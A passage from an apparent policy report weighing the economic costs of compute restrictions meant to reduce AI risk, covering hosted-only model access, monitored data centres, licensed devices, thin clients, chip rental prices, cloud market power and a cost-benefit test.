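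With licensed computers, a longer licence leaves more time to repair an outage but also more time to evade control. Monitored data centres largely avoid this trade-off. If the monitoring system fails for a day, the chips can continue with jobs already approved, and inspectors can check the logs and the building once the system is working again. An operator can't easily hide thousands of chips in a day, and a day is rarely long enough to complete a large training run. Most people's computers would not depend on the monitoring system.

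## What the restrictions would cost the economy

Licence servers, inspectors and spare data centres cost money, and the restrictions would also make some lawful work more expensive or impossible. Hosted-only access puts most of the burden on a few AI developers and on companies that would otherwise use those developers' model weights. Licensed devices and thin clients burden almost everyone who owns a computer. In the table, D marks an entry that rests at least partly on data, and R marks one that rests on reasoning alone.

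| Degree of control | Who pays for compliance | How many it affects | Hardware to replace | Lawful uses lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted-only access | Developers of the most capable models (R) | Companies that build on open weights, including nearly half the founders in one survey (D) | None (R) | Retraining a leading model to make a new product, as the company Cursor did (D) |
| Monitored data centres | Compute providers, and large owners and renters of AI chips (R) | From a few hundred organisations to many thousands, depending on the threshold (R) | None, though some chips would have to move (R) | Large private training runs, if the rules prohibit them (R) |
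| Licensed devices | Makers of chips, computers and software (R) | Nearly every computer owner, including most of the 20 million people in the UK who use Microsoft's business software (D) | Every capable computer, over five years or more (R) | Unapproved and home-made programs (R) |
| Thin clients | Server operators, and users through their subscriptions (R) | The same people (D) | Every capable computer, plus new servers to do its work (R) | Offline work, and work that needs an instant response (R) |

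The 20 million figure is a monthly count from the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). It shows the scale of a device rule but not the cost per person. There is too little evidence to add a column for monetary costs.

### Why small companies pay more

Much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on a company's size. A compute provider that has to check its customers needs legal advice, record-keeping software and an auditor, whether it has 50 customers or 50,000. If these cost $500,000 a year, a provider with $10 million in revenue would spend 5% of its revenue on compliance, while one with $10 billion would spend 0.005%. The small provider would have to raise its prices, accept lower profits or close.

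A regulator could exempt small providers, but that would make it easier to split a training run among several of them. Under the November export rule, sellers have to question small data centres as well as large ones.

Licensed devices would create the same problem for software. If approval cost $5,000 per program, a company with a million customers would hardly notice the expense, but someone who maintains a free program in the evenings would probably stop.

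### Distance, bandwidth and offline work

A thin client needs a good connection all day. Streaming video of a desktop takes roughly five megabits per second, or 18 gigabytes over eight hours. Uploading files to the server can be a bigger problem. A film editor with 500 gigabytes of new footage and an upload speed of 20 megabits per second would need more than two days to upload it, while copying it to a fast local disk takes less than half an hour.

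Some people also work without an internet connection, such as on ships, at remote mines or in disaster areas. A crew at sea for three weeks with licensed laptops would need licences that lasted longer than seven days. Thin clients would work only if the ship carried its own approved server.

Monitored data centres would impose almost none of these costs on people with ordinary computers. Hosted-only access would impose them only on people who want the most capable models. However, a factory that uses a model to control machinery may not be able to wait for a distant server to respond, or to halt production whenever the connection fails.

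### What open-weight models are worth

On 22 July 2026 the American start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies signed a letter defending access to foreign open-weight models. They called losing that access "a tax on intelligence". According to the Atlantic Council article by Schnapper-Casteras, the letter cited a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network in which nearly half of respondents used open-weight models to power their products. The survey is weak evidence about businesses in general, because the founders chose whether to answer and both they and Y Combinator profit from cheap models.

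Another investor's survey found even wider use. Tunguz (2025), in *What 375 AI Builders Actually Ship*, reports that 70% of teams with AI products in use had open-source models somewhere in them. The article's chart caption gives 350 of 413 teams, or 85%, so neither figure deserves much confidence. A business that uses an open model "in some capacity" also may not depend on it.

Records of what developers do are better evidence than surveys. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models handled 1.2% of its tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30% at their peaks in 2025, according to a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z that the Manhattan Institute cites. By April 2026, Chinese laboratories had more than 45% of OpenRouter's weekly volume. But OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes it easy to compare prices, so they probably move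 to cheap models sooner than most companies would.

The economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue also used OpenRouter's data in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025). They estimated that customers worldwide could save about $25 billion a year by switching to open models about as good as the closed ones they were using. Closed models still accounted for about 80% of use. Customers who stay with them may value qualities that benchmarks don't measure, or find switching expensive, so the real saving is probably smaller. Nagle advises the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

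Almost all of this use takes place on servers, so most of it could continue in monitored data centres, and even under a thin-client mandate that allowed the same models. Hosted-only access threatens it more directly. The Manhattan Institute points out that when a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with servers can offer the model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of the computing. If the developer keeps the weights, it can set the price alone, so even customers who have never downloaded a model would pay more.

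Companies would also lose a starting point for their own products. In March 2026 Cursor, which sells an AI programming assistant, launched Composer 2, a model it made by training Kimi K2.5 further on programming, according to Heavybit's *The Base Layer Will Be Open*, an investor's article. Anthropic and OpenAI sell competing assistants, so Cursor had good reason not to depend on their models. A hosted-only rule covering only the world's two or three strongest models would not have affected Kimi K2.5, but a rule broad enough to include it would have left Cursor to train a model from scratch or keep depending on its competitors.

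### What shared hardware saves

Most computers are idle most of the time. Suppose 1,000 office workers each need a fast processor for 5% of the working day, at random times. On average, 50 of them need one at any moment, and 75 shared processors would almost always be enough, so the company could buy 75 instead of 1,000. It would still have to buy 1,000 screens and simple terminals. If half the staff ran their monthly accounts at the same time, it would need 500 processors.

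Sharing saves even more with language models. To produce one token, a chip must read all of the model's weights from memory. An H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it can read the compressed 35-gigabyte model described earlier about 96 times a second, which gives a single user at most 96 tokens a second. But the chip can use each reading for many users at once, so 20 people could share it and each get nearly the same speed, while an owner who uses it alone wastes most of its capacity.

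Companies can get these savings without a mandate, and those that benefit from shared hardware already rent it. A mandate would mainly affect companies that have worked out that owning hardware is cheaper for them.

### Renting or buying a chip

By late 2026, renting an H100 cost about $2 to $12 an hour, depending on the provider and the terms. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* cites a market median of about $3.39. Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H100 Price Guide 2026* gives the company's own rate as $3.49 from 5 October, and IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated that month, lists $5.97 for reserved chips on Amazon's cloud. The $2 assumed in earlier examples is now near the bottom of the range.

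An H100 chip alone cost $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026). At $30,000, buying one costs the same as renting at $3.39 an hour for about 8,850 hours, or 12 months of constant use. But a chip can't run without a server. A complete system with eight H100s cost at least $400,000, or at least $50,000 per chip, according to Fluence's *NVIDIA H100 Deep Dive*. Most of these figures come from companies that rent out chips or help others do so, and may overstate the cost of buying.

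An owner also pays for power, space and staff, so buying breaks even with renting after P / (r − c) hours of use, where P is the purchase price, r is the hourly rent and c is the owner's hourly running cost. With P at $50,000, r at $3.39 and c assumed to be $0.40, that is about 16,700 hours, or 23 months of constant use. At Amazon's rent of $5.97 an hour, it would be about 12 months.

The next table uses the same prices and assumes that the chip is worthless after four years.

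| Use of one chip | Hours in four years | Cost of renting | Cost of owning | What a ban on owning would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the time | 35,040 | $118,800 | $64,000 | $54,800 |
| Half the time | 17,520 | $59,400 | $57,000 | $2,400 |
| 40 hours a week | 8,320 | $28,200 | $53,300 | Nothing |
| 10 hours a month | 480 | $1,600 | $50,200 | Nothing |

The two lighter users would rent anyway, so a ban takes away an option they don't want. Someone who keeps the chip busy all the time would pay almost twice as much. A long contract would reduce the extra cost. A one-year contract cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 in October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. At $2.35, the ban would add about $18,000 instead of $54,800, but a price rise of almost 40% in five months is a reason to own. Chips without a long contract were also sold out in early 2026, so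 some customers could not rent at any advertised price.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues wouldn't impose most of this cost, because it lets owners keep their chips in a monitored facility. Owners would still pay for the move and the inspections, and the treaty's supporters concede that there would be wider losses too. A thin-client mandate would impose all of this cost, including on owners of ordinary computers.

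### Market power

Shared hardware is cheap for providers to run, but customers benefit only if competition makes providers pass on the saving. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) concluded that competition was not working well. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and their spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020.

| Company | Share of basic computing and storage, UK and EEA, 2024 | Share of services for building and running applications |
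|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| Amazon | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

Data centres cost a great deal to build, and a company that fails can't recover most of the money. This discourages new competitors, as do the lower average costs of larger providers. For several years Microsoft and Amazon had earned returns substantially above their cost of capital. The regulator calculated that prices 5% above the competitive level would cost customers about £500 million a year, but it did not estimate how much they were actually overpaying.

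Fewer than 1% of customers change provider in a given year. One obstacle was egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out of their clouds. There were also technical obstacles, because each cloud has its own features and interfaces, and staff who know one can't easily work with another. Customers told the CMA that the clouds offered good quality and advantages over their own machines, so some may stay because they are satisfied. But many also said that switching was not worth it.

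Microsoft has another advantage because it owns widely used business software. For some products, it charged Amazon and Google more to offer the software than it charged some of its own cloud customers to use it. Under a thin-client mandate, a company that owned both the programs and the servers could do the same to every competitor.

The customers in the investigation could still run programs on their own machines, which limits what a cloud provider can charge even if few of them switch back. Thin clients would remove that option, and with it the limit on prices, so a government that required them would probably have to regulate prices as well. Licensed devices would mostly preserve the limit, and monitoring large data centres would not affect it for anyone with ordinary computing needs.

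Hosted-only access could also reduce competition among AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic together received more than 60% of the venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). Axios describes open-weight models as a threat to the two companies' dominance. A rule against publishing the weights of strong models would remove that threat, whether or not it improved safety.

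#### How the regulator responded

The investigation recommended that the CMA consider giving Microsoft and Amazon "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would have let it set binding rules for them. In March 2026 the CMA's board instead chose voluntary steps, listed in the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). Both companies would drop egress fees for customers who leave, lower them for customers who use several clouds, and connect their data centres directly to those of rivals.

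By October, AWS and Microsoft had both dropped their fees for leaving and had begun to connect with Google, according to *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026). Managing logins across several clouds is still difficult, as is moving a whole system between them. The CMA plans another review in spring 2027 and may still open a full investigation.

The CMA has made more use of its formal powers over Microsoft's software. In October it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status for that software, and its *Proposed decision* (2026) sets 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final ruling. The status would let the CMA act on the prices Microsoft charges rival clouds for its software, as the law firm Macfarlanes explains in *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026). Microsoft disputes the CMA's view and says all its products are open and work with others.

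More than a year after finding a problem, the regulator has removed one fee and is still working on the other remedies. A government would need these remedies in place before making cloud computing compulsory, because customers would then have no alternative while they waited.

### Countries without large data centres

In 2025, researchers at the University of Oxford found publicly rentable AI data centres in only about 30 countries. People elsewhere already depend on foreign providers for the largest models. Restrictions that covered more kinds of computing would make them depend on foreign providers for those too.

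Suppose a country has a million computer users and no large data centre. If each user paid $20 a month for a remote desktop, $240 million a year would go to foreign companies. The country probably imports its computers now, but a $500 computer that lasts five years costs $100 a year, or $100 million a year for all the users. Remote desktops would also respond more slowly. A server 6,000 kilometres away adds at least 60 milliseconds to each response, and a link through a high-orbit satellite adds almost half a second. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimates that about 2.2 billion people didn't use the internet in 2025. They would need a connection before they could use thin clients.

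A country without its own data centre could build one, but a small data centre would cost more per user. Several neighbouring countries could share one if each trusted the others with its files and with the power to switch off its machines.

Some forms of central computing help poorer countries. A university that can't afford to buy chips at $50,000 each can rent one for a few dollars an hour. Further training a 70-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens, perhaps in a language that large companies neglect, takes about 29 hours on one chip and costs about $100 at the median rent. Preparing the text would cost far more. But the university can retrain a model only if the developer has published its weights or offers retraining as a service. Monitoring large data centres would cost these countries little as long as foreign providers kept serving them. Allowing only hosted access to models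 could cost them more, and chip export limits could make even renting difficult.

### How much safety would justify the cost

A restriction is worth its cost if the losses it prevents are larger on average. Let C be its yearly cost, including the value of lost lawful uses, and L the size of the loss it is meant to prevent. If the restriction lowers the yearly chance of that loss from p to q, it passes the test when

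(p − q) × L > C.

The smallest reduction that would justify the restriction is therefore C / L.

A hypothetical restriction might cost $100 billion a year and guard against a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage, a little less than a year of world output. To justify its cost, it would have to lower the yearly chance of that catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. If it halved the risk, the risk without it would have to be at least 0.2% a year.

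Someone who puts the risk at 1% a year would expect the restriction to prevent $500 billion of losses a year, five times its cost. Someone who puts it at one in 100,000 would expect it to prevent $500 million, at a cost of $200 for each dollar saved. Both could agree on the price of chips, the market shares and the cost of compliance. Past catastrophes cannot settle the matter, because nobody has yet used AI to cause one on this scale. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects superintelligence to kill everyone, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades of gradual change, so their estimates of the risk differ.

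The value of L is also disputed. Measuring it by damage to output leaves out the value of lives, and people who count all the future generations that extinction would prevent may put L thousands of times higher. Almost any restriction then passes the test, including some that hardly work. The same reasoning applies to dangers the restriction itself creates, such as a lasting dictatorship that controls everyone's computers, so q must include them too.

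The test should also compare each restriction with the next cheapest one rather than with doing nothing. Suppose data-centre monitoring would already remove 40% of the risk in the example, and adding device locks would raise the total to 50%. If the locks cost an extra $100 billion a year, that money would buy only the last 10 percentage points of risk reduction. To justify the expense, the risk would have to be at least 1% a year, five times the earlier figure.
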